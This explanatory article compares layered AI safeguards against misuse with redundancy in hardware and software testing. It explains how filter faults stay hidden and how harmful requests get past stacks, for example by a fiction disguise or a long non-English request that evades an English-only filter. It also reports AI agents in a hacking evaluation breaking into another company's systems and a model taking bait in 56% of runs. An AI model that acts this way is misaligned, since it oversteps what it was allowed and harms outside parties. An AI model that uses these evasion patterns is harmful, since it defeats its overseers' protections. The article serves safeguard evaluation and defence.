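# Testing layered AI safeguards one component at a time and as a whole

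## What layered safeguards are and what can be tested

Layered safeguards are separate protections that a developer places around one AI model, so that a harmful request has to get past all of them to do damage. Developers use several because every protection they know how to build lets some harmful requests through. The model is usually a large language model, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. OpenAI and Anthropic build their most extensive protections against people who want help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Each protection is a *layer*, and all the layers of one deployed product, in their working order, form its *stack*.

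The stack is also why testing an AI model and testing an AI product can give different results. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines a model as the trained neural network with its architecture and weights, and a system as the result of integrating that model into something larger. Much of the published safety testing covers models, although the public uses systems.

### One request on its way through

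Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus. In a typical stack of safeguards, the request first goes to an input filter, a smaller model (often called a *classifier*) that scores it for harm. If the score is above the developer's threshold, the filter blocks the request before it reaches the main model. Otherwise the main model receives it. The next layer is refusal training, in which the developer taught the main model to decline requests like this one. If the model answers anyway, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it or while the text is streaming.

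Output filters differ in what input they receive. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose output filter receives both the request and the answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) evaluated a small pipeline whose output filter received only the answer. That filter let through replies to some clearly objectionable questions because the replies themselves looked mild.

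An account ban acts more slowly than a filter. In Clymer and colleagues' stack, the filters log every request they block. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer may report the worst cases to the authorities. A ban cannot retract an answer the user has already received, so it matters when an attacker needs many tries or many answers, and when identity checks at sign-up make a new account hard to get.

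A harmful request gets answered only if the input filter misses it, the model complies, the output filter misses the answer, and the user's account is still open. This is called a *joint miss*. Cognetti and Krishnamachari sort every request by how it ends: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses it, the output filter blocks it, or the user gets an answer. An answer is the only bad outcome for a harmful request and the only good one for a harmless request. A *false refusal* is a harmless request that goes unanswered because of a safeguard, whichever layer caused it. Adding a filter without changing anything else can therefore only reduce joint misses and add false refusals.

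Commercial stacks have more parts than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text and a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI also monitors all conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier flags material related to biological, chemical or cyber risk and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response.

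A blocked request can still get an answer. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that when a biology request sets off Fable 5's classifiers, it goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. The user gets a weaker answer, and anyone counting false refusals has to decide whether to include these cases.

### Where an evaluator can test

Evaluators can test this arrangement at several points, and the results answer different questions.

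The *helpful-only model* is a version that the developer trains to answer every request. It has no safeguards, so evaluators use it to find out what an attacker would gain by defeating all of them. Testing a model that refuses can hide this, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens can get the same score as one that cannot answer it. OpenAI reports helpful-only results for its most sensitive biology evaluations because it has trained its released models to refuse in many of those areas.

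The *bare model* is the model with no filters around it. If it still has its refusal training, testing it shows how well that training works by itself, against either plain requests or *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that attackers design to get past refusals. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak evaluations on the bare model with refusal training, and cautions that they measure only one layer of its safeguards.

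A *component test* is a test of one filter, or of the bare model. Testing a filter doesn't require the main model. The tester feeds the filter labeled examples and counts how many harmful ones it lets through and how many harmless ones it flags. A layer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it lets through when tested alone. The boundary between layers is partly a matter of choice. For example, OpenAI's misuse monitor has two tiers, a fast classifier and a reasoning model, but OpenAI reports their performance together, so a poor classifier and an excellent reasoning model would show up as a single middling number.

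An *end-to-end test* runs on the assembled stack and records only whether harm gets through. This usually means red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system with the developer's permission. Testers still tend to leave something out. Clymer and colleagues, for example, would not actually ban their red team, because repeated bans would leave attackers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. In their main evaluation, attackers instead learn when they would have been banned and have a penalty added to their recorded time. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

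Finally, testers can evaluate the stack as a developer offers it to a given class of user. Anthropic released one model as Fable 5, for general use with additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Results can differ greatly between classes of user. On tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a security flaw, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI wanted the higher rate for those users, but it would be alarming for everybody else, so an end-to-end result is close to useless if readers aren't told which users it covers.

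In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute accepts red-teaming of all safeguards combined or of individual components as evidence that safeguards are sufficient. The two kinds of evidence can support opposite conclusions, and some terms from reliability engineering help explain how.

### Faults, failures and rates

A *fault* is something wrong inside a component, such as a badly set threshold. A *failure* is the visible bad result, in this case a harmful answer reaching a user. A *latent fault* is a fault that has not yet produced a failure. *Masking* occurs when one component's correct behaviour hides another component's fault from the observer.

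Layers in a stack routinely mask each other's failures. If a filter misses a harmful request but the model refuses it, the final output doesn't reveal the filter's miss. Karne (2026) argues in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that a filter's catches and misses matter only on requests the model would have answered. Karne tested seven monitors, and all of them were weaker on the requests that the model answered than on those it refused. An ordinary miss rate averages over both groups, so a stack designer needs the *conditional miss rate* instead, which is a layer's miss rate on the cases that the other layers have missed.

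For attacks, evaluators most often quote the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result from the system tested. The rate depends on the attacker, and a fixed list of prompts is a much weaker test than an *adaptive attacker*, who adjusts each attempt to the defence. It also depends on how the testers recognise a harmful result. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a keyword search for refusals and counted every other response as an answer. When one of them read 40 of these supposed answers to harmful prompts, 34 contained harmful material and six were safe.

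*Residual risk* is the expected harm that remains with all safeguards in place, and the attack success rate is only one ingredient of it. For a single route to large-scale harm, Clymer and colleagues write the yearly risk as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to put in, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who puts in time $t$. An attempt here is a much bigger thing than a prompt. It means a novice who spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. Safeguards enter the formula through $p(t)$. Each useful answer now costs extra hours of hunting for jailbreaks and replacing accounts, so an attacker has got less far by any given date, and more of them give up before they succeed. To find what the AI system itself contributes,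 the developer subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had deployed it.

The same attack success rate can therefore go with very different risks. For example, two services might each let through one attack in a thousand. One runs a weak model that can provide nothing beyond what is in a library. The other runs a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and attackers try it a million times a year. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses "residual attack success rate" for what gets past a whole stack. This rate is useful, but it would be the same for both services.

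### A pass that hides a fault, and a fail that users never meet

Suppose a stack has a strong input filter and, further along, an output filter. During an update, an engineer switches the output filter off and forgets to switch it back on. The evaluation team then sends its usual set of harmful requests. The input filter blocks all of them, so no harmful answer comes out and the end-to-end test passes, as it did the week before. That result is accurate, but the developer still believes both filters are working when only the input filter is.

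This fault can go unnoticed for a long time. It surfaces when somebody finds a wording that the input filter misses and the model complies with, or when the developer narrows the input filter to help legitimate users. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that stopped almost all biology queries, then retrained them and in August 2026 reported about 85% fewer biology-related reroutings in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content. But any such change also sends more traffic to the safeguards behind the filter, so someone should check that those are running too.

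A component test would quickly find the dead output filter by giving it a harmful text and checking whether it blocks it. An *ablation test*, which repeats an end-to-end test with one layer switched off, would also find it if the testers switch off the input filter, because every harmful request that the model complies with would then get through. Switching off the output filter would change nothing, since it already wasn't working. But nothing would change with a working output filter either, if the input filter had left it nothing to catch. Engineers of redundant hardware know this problem well, because spare parts can fail unnoticed. How much protection the stack has lost depends on the miss rates of the layers that still work.

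The opposite mistake is to test the bare model and treat its failures as the product's. Cognetti and Krishnamachari sent 720 harmful prompts to a small open model without filters, which had only the refusal behavior it learned in training. It answered 527 of them, or 73.2%. With an input filter added, it answered 17, or 2.4%, so the bare-model result alone would have greatly overstated the filtered system's failure rate. The filter also raised false refusals from 3 to 27 out of 250 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts came from public test sets, so the 2.4% is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who sets out to beat it.

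*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports a similar gap for jailbreaks. At least one safety filter could detect nearly every technique in its evaluation, so earlier tests on models alone may have overstated how well these attacks work in practice.

The gap also appears when the model misbehaves without any user asking for harm. After AI agents running a hacking evaluation broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a test with bait targets placed around a very hard task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of runs without production safeguards. OpenAI warns that this rate does not describe normal use, and believes from retrospective tests that its production safeguards would have prevented the real break-in.

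A bare-model failure still matters. Refusal training is the safeguard that remains when the filters miss something, and the same model may reach other users with fewer filters, as Mythos 5 does. If the bare model fails and the whole stack passes, the developer knows that the filters prevented the failures in those test cases, but not yet how well they would work in others.

How much can a developer learn about the whole stack from testing one layer, and about each layer from testing the whole stack? If time and money are short, how should evaluators decide whether to test the model, a single filter, or the complete system?

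## How redundancy hides faults in hardware and safety systems

Engineers have built backup parts into aircraft, cars and industrial plants for decades, long enough to learn how those parts fail. Redundancy is valuable because the system's output stays the same when one part breaks, but this also hides the fault.

### Three copies and a vote

In *triple modular redundancy*, a designer builds three copies of a circuit, gives them the same inputs, and adds a voter, a small circuit that outputs whatever at least two copies agree on. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) uses a one-bit memory cell built this way. Three bits store the same value, writing sets all three at once, and reading returns the majority.

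Suppose bit A sticks permanently at 0. When the cell should hold a 1, the voter receives 0, 1, 1 and correctly outputs 1. When the cell should hold a 0, the voter receives 0, 0, 0 and correctly outputs 0. These are the only two cases, so the fault can't be detected from the output alone. If bit B then sticks at 0 as well, the voter receives 0, 0, 1 whenever the cell should hold a 1, and it wrongly outputs 0.

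To the user, this looks like a system that worked perfectly until a single fault destroyed it, although bit A may have been dead for years. (If bit B had stuck at 1 instead, the two broken bits would have cancelled out and the output would have followed bit C. So a cell with two dead bits out of three can also pass every test.)

Castro and colleagues rightly describe this kind of masking as highly desirable for critical systems. But a tester who reads only the output won't notice the fault any more than the user does.

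### Faults that no test of the outputs can find

A tester could open up the memory cell and read each bit separately, but that is often impractical inside a logic circuit. Testers instead have to feed in patterns of 0s and 1s and check what comes out. They usually model a defect as a wire stuck at 0 or at 1. To detect it, a pattern must both put the opposite value on the wire, so that the fault changes the value there, and let that change reach an output.

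A tutorial on circuit testing, *Basic test concepts*, has an example where this is impossible. The circuit is a switch that outputs A when the control signal C is 0, and B when C is 1. In the formula, a plus sign means "or" and a bar means "not":

$$F = A\bar{C} + BC + AB$$

The term $AB$ is redundant, because whenever A and B are both 1, one of the other two terms is already 1. Suppose the wire carrying $AB$ sticks at 0. The fault changes the wire's value only when A and B are both 1, and then the output is 1 with or without the fault, whatever C is. The designer included the term to prevent a brief false 0 at the output while C switches from 1 to 0. A tester who watched for that glitch could find the fault, but comparing settled outputs will never reveal it.

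*Fault Detection in Redundant Circuits* (Friedman, 1967) showed that a fault that changes no output can still make a circuit's tests unreliable. Engineers often design a set of tests on the assumption that the circuit contains only one fault. If an undetectable fault is already there when another one occurs, the tests may no longer work. Friedman took this as a reason, besides economy, to remove some kinds of redundancy from circuits. The single-fault assumption may still be safe for some useful kinds of redundancy. Friedman's example is redundancy that prevents glitches, like the term $AB$ above.

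*Fault Modeling and Simulation*, a set of course notes, describes a small circuit in which one test pattern detects that a certain wire is stuck at 0. If another wire has an undetectable fault, the same pattern no longer detects the stuck wire.

The notes also show that two faults can hide each other even when either one alone would be easy to find. In their example, a set of six test patterns detects every possible single fault in the circuit. Pattern 1001 is the only one that catches wire b stuck at 1 and the only one that catches wire c stuck at 1. When both wires are stuck at 1, the circuit gives the correct output for 1001, so it passes the whole test.

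Hidden faults also complicate repairs. Engineers often diagnose a circuit by comparing its responses with those that known single faults would produce. *On Undetectable Faults and Fault Diagnosis* (2010) points out that an undetectable fault can change the circuit's responses and make the diagnosis less accurate.

### Two channels and ten years of passed tests

How much protection a hidden fault costs depends on how long it stays hidden. Take an emergency shutdown system with two identical channels, either of which can stop the plant by itself. Each channel fails at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ per hour, or about once in eleven years, and a dead channel gives no sign until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. Assume that the channels fail independently. (Real channels can also fail together, for example through a shared power supply, so a real pair is worse than this.)

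Start with just one channel, which a crew tests every $\tau$ hours and repairs if necessary. At $t$ hours after a test, the chance that it is dead is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, or approximately $\lambda t$ when that is small. An emergency can come at any moment, so the number that matters is the average over the whole interval, which engineers call the average probability of failure on demand:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

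For a yearly test, $\tau$ is 8,760 hours and the result is about 0.044, so the channel would fail in roughly one emergency out of 23.

With two channels, and a crew that tests each of them every year, the system fails only if both are dead:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda\tau)^2}{3}$$

This comes to about 0.0026, or one failure in every 390 emergencies. Adding a channel makes the system about 17 times less likely to fail when needed.

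Now suppose the crew tests only the pair. Once a year they trigger the system and check that the plant shuts down. It shuts down if either channel works, so a pass shows only that at least one does, and the crew has no reason to repair anything. After ten years $\lambda t$ is 0.876, which is too large for the approximation. The exact formula gives the chance that a given channel is dead as $q = 1 - e^{-0.876} \approx 0.584$.

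The pair passes its test with probability $1 - q^2 \approx 0.659$. The probability that exactly one channel is dead is $2q(1-q) \approx 0.486$. Given a pass, then,

$$P(\text{one channel dead} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{2q(1-q)}{1-q^2} = \frac{2q}{1+q} \approx 0.74$$

The nine earlier passes don't change this number, because a channel that works in year ten must also have worked in years one to nine. The same formula gives 15% after one year and 52% after five.

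After the tenth pass, the crew probably believes it has a redundant pair, but the odds are almost three to one that it has a single channel. Over the following year, the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.033, roughly thirteen times what the crew would expect from a working pair.

Three copies with a vote do even worse in the long run. The system needs at least two working copies, so if each copy works with probability $p$, the system works with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. This is lower than $p$ once $p$ drops below one half, which happens after about eight years without repair at this failure rate. At ten years, the three copies with their voter have a 38% chance of working, compared with 42% for a single copy.

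### Limits on how long a fault can hide

The obvious remedy is to test each channel separately, which plant engineers call a *proof test*. The crew isolates channel B, checks that channel A can stop the plant alone, and then does the reverse. If the crew does this every year and repairs any faults it finds, the pair's probability of failure returns to 0.0026.

ISO 26262, a safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, addresses this kind of problem. Its part on hardware calls for mechanisms that prevent faults from becoming latent, and for a time limit on detecting faults that are dangerous only in combination (ISO, 2018). For the two strictest of its four safety levels, the limit can be one cycle from power-up to power-down if the designers have not set their own, so a car may check its safeguards about once per trip.

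The standard also has designers calculate a *latent-fault metric*, the share of faults, weighted by how often they occur, that don't stay hidden. It excludes faults that can cause a dangerous failure on their own, because a separate metric covers those. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a latent fault as one that is neither detected by a safety mechanism nor noticed by the driver within the time limit. Siemens, which sells software for simulating defects in circuits, notes that designers can't measure this metric by injecting one defect at a time, since a latent defect by definition causes no failure by itself.

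Sometimes a designer can expose many more hidden faults just by recording what the redundancy does. Engineers need to know when a memory corrects an error, even if its users don't. In *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues analysed a decoder that corrects single-bit memory errors and detects double errors, with a separate signal for reporting each. With only the double-error signal in use, the analysis gave 40% coverage of hidden faults in the part of the decoder used only for diagnostics, and 15.7% in the part that handles data. Using the single-error signal as well raised coverage to 89.5% and 47.7%, respectively.

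The aviation rules are stricter and more explicit. *CS-25 Amendment 24*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) certification text for large aeroplanes, requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Its paragraph CS 25.1309 also addresses latent failures, which are hidden and can combine with other failures. A manufacturer must first try to eliminate a significant latent failure, for instance by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. If that is impractical, the manufacturer must shorten the time the failure can last, preferably with automatic checks at power-up or before the first flight of the day. EASA regards scheduled maintenance at long intervals as a poor substitute.

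Some catastrophes may still be only two failures away, with one of the two able to stay hidden for more than one flight. For these the manufacturer has to show that

- further redundancy is impractical;
- once a hidden failure is present, the chance of the catastrophe is "remote", meaning of the order of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour or less;
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one evident failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

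EASA calculates the probability of a latent failure as $\lambda\tau$, the failure rate multiplied by the longest time the failure could be present. The plant calculation gave $\lambda\tau/2$ because it used the average probability, whereas EASA uses the probability on the last flight before an inspection, when it is highest. With a yearly check, each channel of the shutdown system would have a probability of 0.0876 by EASA's method, about 88 times the limit. The crew would have to check each channel every 100 hours to comply.

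EASA adopted this text in January 2020. The US Federal Aviation Administration followed more than four years later with very similar limits. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), some accidents and incidents happened partly because design standards did too little about latent failures. Until then, the FAA could certify an aeroplane in which a latent failure plus one more failure would cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers already scheduled inspections for such failures as industry practice, and the new rule makes the necessary inspections mandatory.

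The FAA also allows an exception that EASA's text does not contain. A manufacturer need not eliminate a latent failure, or minimise how long it stays hidden, if it can show that the system would still meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous failures with that failure already present.

### The case against defence in depth

The parts described so far failed on their own. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, and James Reason, a British psychologist, argued that organisations also wear down their own defences, and that having several defences makes this easier.

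*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how layers of protection hide faults in a plant. An operator who bypasses an alarm that keeps going off, or a manager who postpones maintenance on a backup pump, saves time or money immediately and sees no bad result, because the other layers hold. Elsewhere in the organisation, other people make similar savings, each assuming the other layers are intact. Under constant pressure to cut costs, the layers weaken together. Rasmussen thought that disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl happened this way, rather than through a coincidence of independent faults.

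In *Human Error* (1990), Reason distinguished active errors, whose effects appear almost at once, from latent ones, such as a bad design or maintenance decision, which can lie dormant until something else triggers them. Defences in depth make a system harder for the people who run it to understand and allow latent errors to accumulate. Reason is now associated with the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that an interim report for the Seoul summit on advanced AI highlighted the model. Having several layers is reassuring if the holes stay fixed, but Reason and Rasmussen were worried about holes that open or grow unnoticed.

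The usual reply is that redundancy still lowers risk if someone checks each part, and the shutdown example supports this. With yearly checks on each channel, the pair is 17 times less likely to fail on demand than one channel. Even without checks or repairs, the pair has a 66% chance of working after ten years, compared with 42% for a single channel.

However, that arithmetic keeps the failure rate and the test interval fixed, and Rasmussen's point is that people change them once they know another layer is there. If the crew lets the interval between separate tests slip from one year to between four and five, the pair becomes no better than a single channel tested yearly. That margin is fairly generous, but a crew that sees only passes from the pair can't tell how much of it is left.

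Rasmussen and Reason therefore have a strong case against layers that nobody checks, but checking the layers makes that case much weaker. In practice, it is hard to make sure the checks continue when money is short, and the FAA's decision to make customary inspections mandatory looks like the right kind of response.

### How far AI filters behave like redundant hardware

The output filter that an engineer forgot to switch back on is much like a dead shutdown channel, and the hardware remedies work well on it. They also take less work than in a plant, because a developer can automate each filter's component test and raise an alarm if the filter lets the test text through. If updates silently disable a given filter about once a year, a daily check keeps the chance that it is off at any given moment to at most 1 in 365. An hourly check reduces that to at most 1 in 8,760, which is well within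 the aviation limit.

These checks need separate test texts because a request that the input filter blocks never reaches the layers behind it, so even perfect logs of ordinary traffic wouldn't show what those layers would have done. In triple modular redundancy, by contrast, all three copies process every input, so an engineer can compare them and spot the one that disagrees.

The comparison is limited because a passed test proves more about a shutdown channel than about a filter. A shutdown channel wears out at some random moment, and in the calculation above it then fails in every emergency. One successful test therefore shows that it would work in any emergency that day. Blocking a test text shows that a filter is running, but the filter may still miss a different wording of the same request. It could have missed that wording on the day the developer installed it, and it will probably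 miss it again tomorrow, because the miss isn't caused by wear.

Reliability engineers call failures of this kind systematic, and Microchip warns that basic redundancy does not prevent them, because both elements would fail in the same way. Although a second copy of the same valve makes a plant safer, a second copy of a filter with the same settings adds almost no protection against a wording that the first one misses.

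The other big difference is that AI safeguards face attackers. In the shutdown example, the chance that both channels are dead is the product of two small probabilities, because nobody is trying to disable both. People who attack a stack of safeguards look for wordings that get past every layer. *Mixed-level identification of fault redundancy in microprocessors* (Oyeniran, Ubar and colleagues, 2019) describes a small processor unit in which certain faults would show up only if two control signals were both 0. No instruction uses that combination, so the faults are undetectable and harmless. A filter fault that shows up only on inputs no ordinary user would send can still do harm, because attackers will try those inputs.

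Aviation regulators also have to deal with systematic faults, and they don't rely on testing alone. EASA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its states or there would be too many tests. Instead of exhaustive testing, it lets manufacturers rely on *development assurance*, a disciplined process of checking requirements, design and implementation. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI developers can't yet do the equivalent, because a trained model's inner workings are too opaque to understand as well as this kind of assurance requires. They propose surrounding the model with simpler guards, the last of which would be conventionally engineered components that people can analyse.

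Many of the guards in the stacks that AI companies have described are trained models. Developers have to rely heavily on tests to find out what these guards will miss, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient where people need very high confidence.

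## Why software needs both unit tests and system tests

Conventional software also has faults that don't come from wear. A bug is present from the day a programmer writes it, but it does visible damage only when certain inputs trigger it. Programmers look for bugs at two levels. A *unit test* runs one piece of a program alone, like a component test of a filter. A *system test* runs the whole program and checks its output, like an end-to-end test of a stack. Software researchers have explained in some detail why a pass at one level guarantees little at the other.

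### Two axioms about test sets

Testers need a rule for deciding when they have tested enough. A common rule requires the tests to run every statement in the program, and a stricter one requires them to cover every route through it. A set of tests that satisfies the chosen rule is *adequate*. In 1986 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed ten axioms about adequacy. *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* (Rosenblum, 1997) explains that eight of them apply to all software and the other two concern programs made of parts.

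Under the axiom of *antidecomposition*, tests that are adequate for a program may be inadequate for one of its parts. There exist a program $P$, a component $Q$ inside it and a test set $T$ such that

$$T \text{ is adequate for } P, \text{ but } T' \text{ is not adequate for } Q,$$

where $T'$ is the set of values that reach $Q$ when $P$ runs on $T$.

Suppose a program converts every request to lower case and then passes it to a filter. The filter has one routine for text with capital letters and another for text without. The capitals routine can never run inside this program, so tests of the whole program can cover all the code that can run without testing that routine. Any bugs in it do no harm until an engineer removes the conversion step or another team puts the filter in a product without one.

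The axiom of *anticomposition* covers the opposite case, in which adequate tests of the parts are inadequate for the combination. There exist programs $P$ and $Q$ and a test set $T$ such that

$$T \text{ is adequate for } P \text{ and } P(T) \text{ is adequate for } Q, \text{ but } T \text{ is not adequate for } P;Q$$

Here $P(T)$ is what $P$ outputs when it runs on $T$, and $P;Q$ means running $P$ and then $Q$ on its output.

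For example, suppose a translation step is followed by a filter that works only in English. The translation step leaves English requests unchanged and adds an English translation to the end of any other request. The filter checks texts of up to 500 words in full but, to save time, checks only the first 500 words of anything longer. The testers try two harmful requests, a 20-word one in French and a 600-word one in English, and the filter blocks both. Together, these requests cover both routes through each component. Then somebody sends a harmful 600-word request in French. The first 500 words are all French, so the filter never reaches the translation and lets the request through.

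The two tests covered only two of the four routes through the translation step and the filter, even though the testers had checked the filter on the translation step's actual output. If their rule had only required every statement to run once, the two tests would have counted as adequate for the pair as well.

### Testing a part on the inputs it can receive

Rosenblum considers both axioms true but of limited use. Each is only a claim that such programs exist, so it describes the worst case but not how often it arises. Both also rest on the assumptions that a program is one block of statements followed by another, which is a poor match for modern software, and that testers satisfy their rule completely, which they rarely do.

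His repair is to ask which inputs the surrounding program can actually send to a component. For a component $M$ inside a program $P$, let $D_M$ be all the inputs that $M$ accepts. The relevant ones are

$$\{d \in D_M : \text{some input to } P \text{ makes } P \text{ send } d \text{ to } M\}$$

A testing rule divides $D_M$ into classes, such as the inputs that run a particular statement. Unit tests of $M$ are adequate for $P$ if they include a relevant input from every class that contains one. Tests of the whole program are adequate on $M$ if they make $P$ send $M$ a relevant input from each of those classes.

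In the lower-case program, text with capitals is irrelevant to the filter, so testers can skip that routine as long as the filter stays where it is. Under the definition, testers also cannot count long texts as covered if they tried only a long text full of capitals, because the program will never send the filter such a text.

The developer of a component can't foresee every program that will use it, and Rosenblum warns that earlier testing may stop being adequate when someone replaces another component, possibly without the tester's knowledge. For example, narrowing an input filter can make earlier tests of the output filter inadequate. The relevant inputs are also much harder to work out for a stack than for the lower-case program, because nobody can list everything that a trained input filter will let through, so testers have to find out by sampling.

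### The mix of inputs matters too

How often a component fails depends on how often each kind of input arrives. Hamlet, Mason and Woit, in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, propose that developers measure a component's failure rate $f_i$ separately for each class of input. Whoever builds the system then weights these rates by $h_i$, the share of inputs from each class that the component will receive in its actual position:

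$$\text{reliability} = \sum_i h_i(1 - f_i)$$

In their example, component A calculates the square root of $|x - 13|$ and passes it to component B. B fails on 10% of inputs that are zero or negative, on 2% of those above 100, and on none in between. A tester who drew inputs evenly from B's whole range would see it fail about 6% of the time. But A never outputs a negative number and rarely outputs zero, so B seldom gets the inputs it handles worst. When B runs behind A, it fails about 1.5% of the time.

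A component can also do worse because of its position. Hamlet and colleagues point out that the first component can magnify the second one's failures to any degree if its outputs are concentrated where the second one fails. An input filter tends to do this to the safeguards behind it because it removes the easy cases.

Suppose testers have 1,000 harmful requests, 900 plainly worded and 100 disguised as fiction. Tested alone, the second of two filters misses 2% of the plain requests and 40% of the disguised ones, for a total of 58, or 5.8%. When the filters run in sequence, the first blocks 99% of the plain requests and half of the disguised ones, so 9 plain and 50 disguised requests reach the second. The second filter will miss about 20 of these 59, or 34%, even though its miss rate for each kind of request is the same as before.

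Even 34% is probably optimistic, because the method treats all inputs within a class alike, while attackers will look for the particular disguises that work. The method groups inputs this way because users can rarely provide more detail.

The arithmetic for the whole system is different too. In the sequences that Hamlet and colleagues analyse, a failure in either component spoils the result. False refusals work this way, since one layer's mistake is enough to block a legitimate request. But the layers are redundant when it comes to catching harmful requests, so one gets through only if every layer misses it. Hamlet and colleagues say their theory does not yet cover redundant components that fail on the same inputs, and they call this the most important unsolved problem in high-reliability computing.

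### From a fault to a visible failure

Voas, in *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center, gives three conditions that a fault must meet before it causes a failure:

- *Execution*: the program runs the faulty code.
- *Infection*: this leaves the program's internal state different from what it should be, for instance because a variable now has the wrong value.
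- *Propagation*: the wrong state changes the output.

The chance that a random test reveals the fault is therefore

$$P(\text{execution}) \times P(\text{infection} \mid \text{execution}) \times P(\text{propagation} \mid \text{infection})$$

Voas estimates each factor by experiment. For execution, the tester runs the program on random inputs and counts how often it reaches the code in question. For infection, the tester makes a small change to that code, such as swapping one variable for another, and counts how often the program's internal state differs as a result. For propagation, the tester pauses the program just after that code, overwrites one value, lets the program continue and checks whether the output changes. Voas and Miller's *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* gives an example in which the output changes in three attempts out of ten, so the estimate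 is 0.3. The tester only needs to see whether something changed and doesn't need to know the correct output.

The same conditions apply to a stack of safeguards. Suppose the input filter's training data hardly mentioned a certain toxin. Execution happens when a user asks how to make the toxin. Infection happens when the filter returns "allow" instead of "block". Propagation happens only if a harmful answer reaches the user, which the output filter is meant to prevent. If the output filter blocks the answer, the user gets a refusal, just as if the input filter had worked. Voas and Miller would call the input filter's error *cancelled*.

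Faults in the output filter can also stay hidden, but their chain stops at execution. If the input filter blocks a request, the output filter doesn't run, so its fault has no effect.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 requests in an end-to-end test are about the toxin. The input filter wrongly allows all of them, and the later safeguards stop each one with a probability of 98%, independently of the other requests. On average, the test would produce one harmful answer, but there is a chance of $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, that it would produce none and the stack would get a perfect score. A component test of the input filter using the same requests would show all 50 misses.

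Voas and Miller also warn that faults are more likely to stay hidden in code that turns many possible inputs into few possible outputs. A filter that returns only "allow" or "block" is an extreme case. They recommend that such components expose more of their internal state, which programmers usually prefer to keep private. For a filter, the obvious choice is the score. If an update lowers the score of a harmful test text from 0.95 to 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, the filter still blocks the text, but anyone who looks at the scores can see that it nearly let the text through.

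### How often real programs hide their errors

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, measured how often an error disappears before anyone can observe it. They studied 386 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from six open-source Java projects. The repairs for these bugs changed 459 *methods*, the named blocks of code in a Java program. For each bug, they ran the faulty and repaired code on the same inputs and compared the internal states as well as the results. If the states differed but the results did not, the program had masked the error.

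There was no masking in the unit tests. The test generator produced enough inputs for 329 of the methods, which gave 258,372 runs. In 139,010 of these, the bug changed something visible outside the method. In the rest, it had not changed the internal state.

The researchers could run system tests on only one of the six projects, the Closure Compiler, because the other five are libraries. The compiler rewrites JavaScript files in a more compact form. They gave it files from 15 popular JavaScript projects, and 528 runs reached a bug. The output was different in 424 of those runs, and the compiler masked the error in 60, or 11.4%.

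This is a substantial rise, but the 11.4% is less certain than you'd expect from the number of runs. The files triggered only 22 of the compiler's 132 bugs, and only four of those were ever masked. A single bug accounts for 41 of the 60 masked runs, and without it the rate would be 5.8%. The zero for unit tests isn't quite right either, because one of the four bugs was masked before the faulty method ended, but the test generator produced no unit tests for it. Defects4J also contains only bugs that developers found and fixed, so it probably has too few bugs that other code hides well.

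Unit tests may be unusually good at exposing errors in Java programs. Earlier studies, most of them on C programs or with artificial bugs, reported masking rates from under 10% to 78%. Jahangirova and colleagues suspect that errors are masked less often in Java because its programs are usually divided into small methods. In 35% of the methods, the repair changed a return statement or added an early exit, so it affected the method's result directly.

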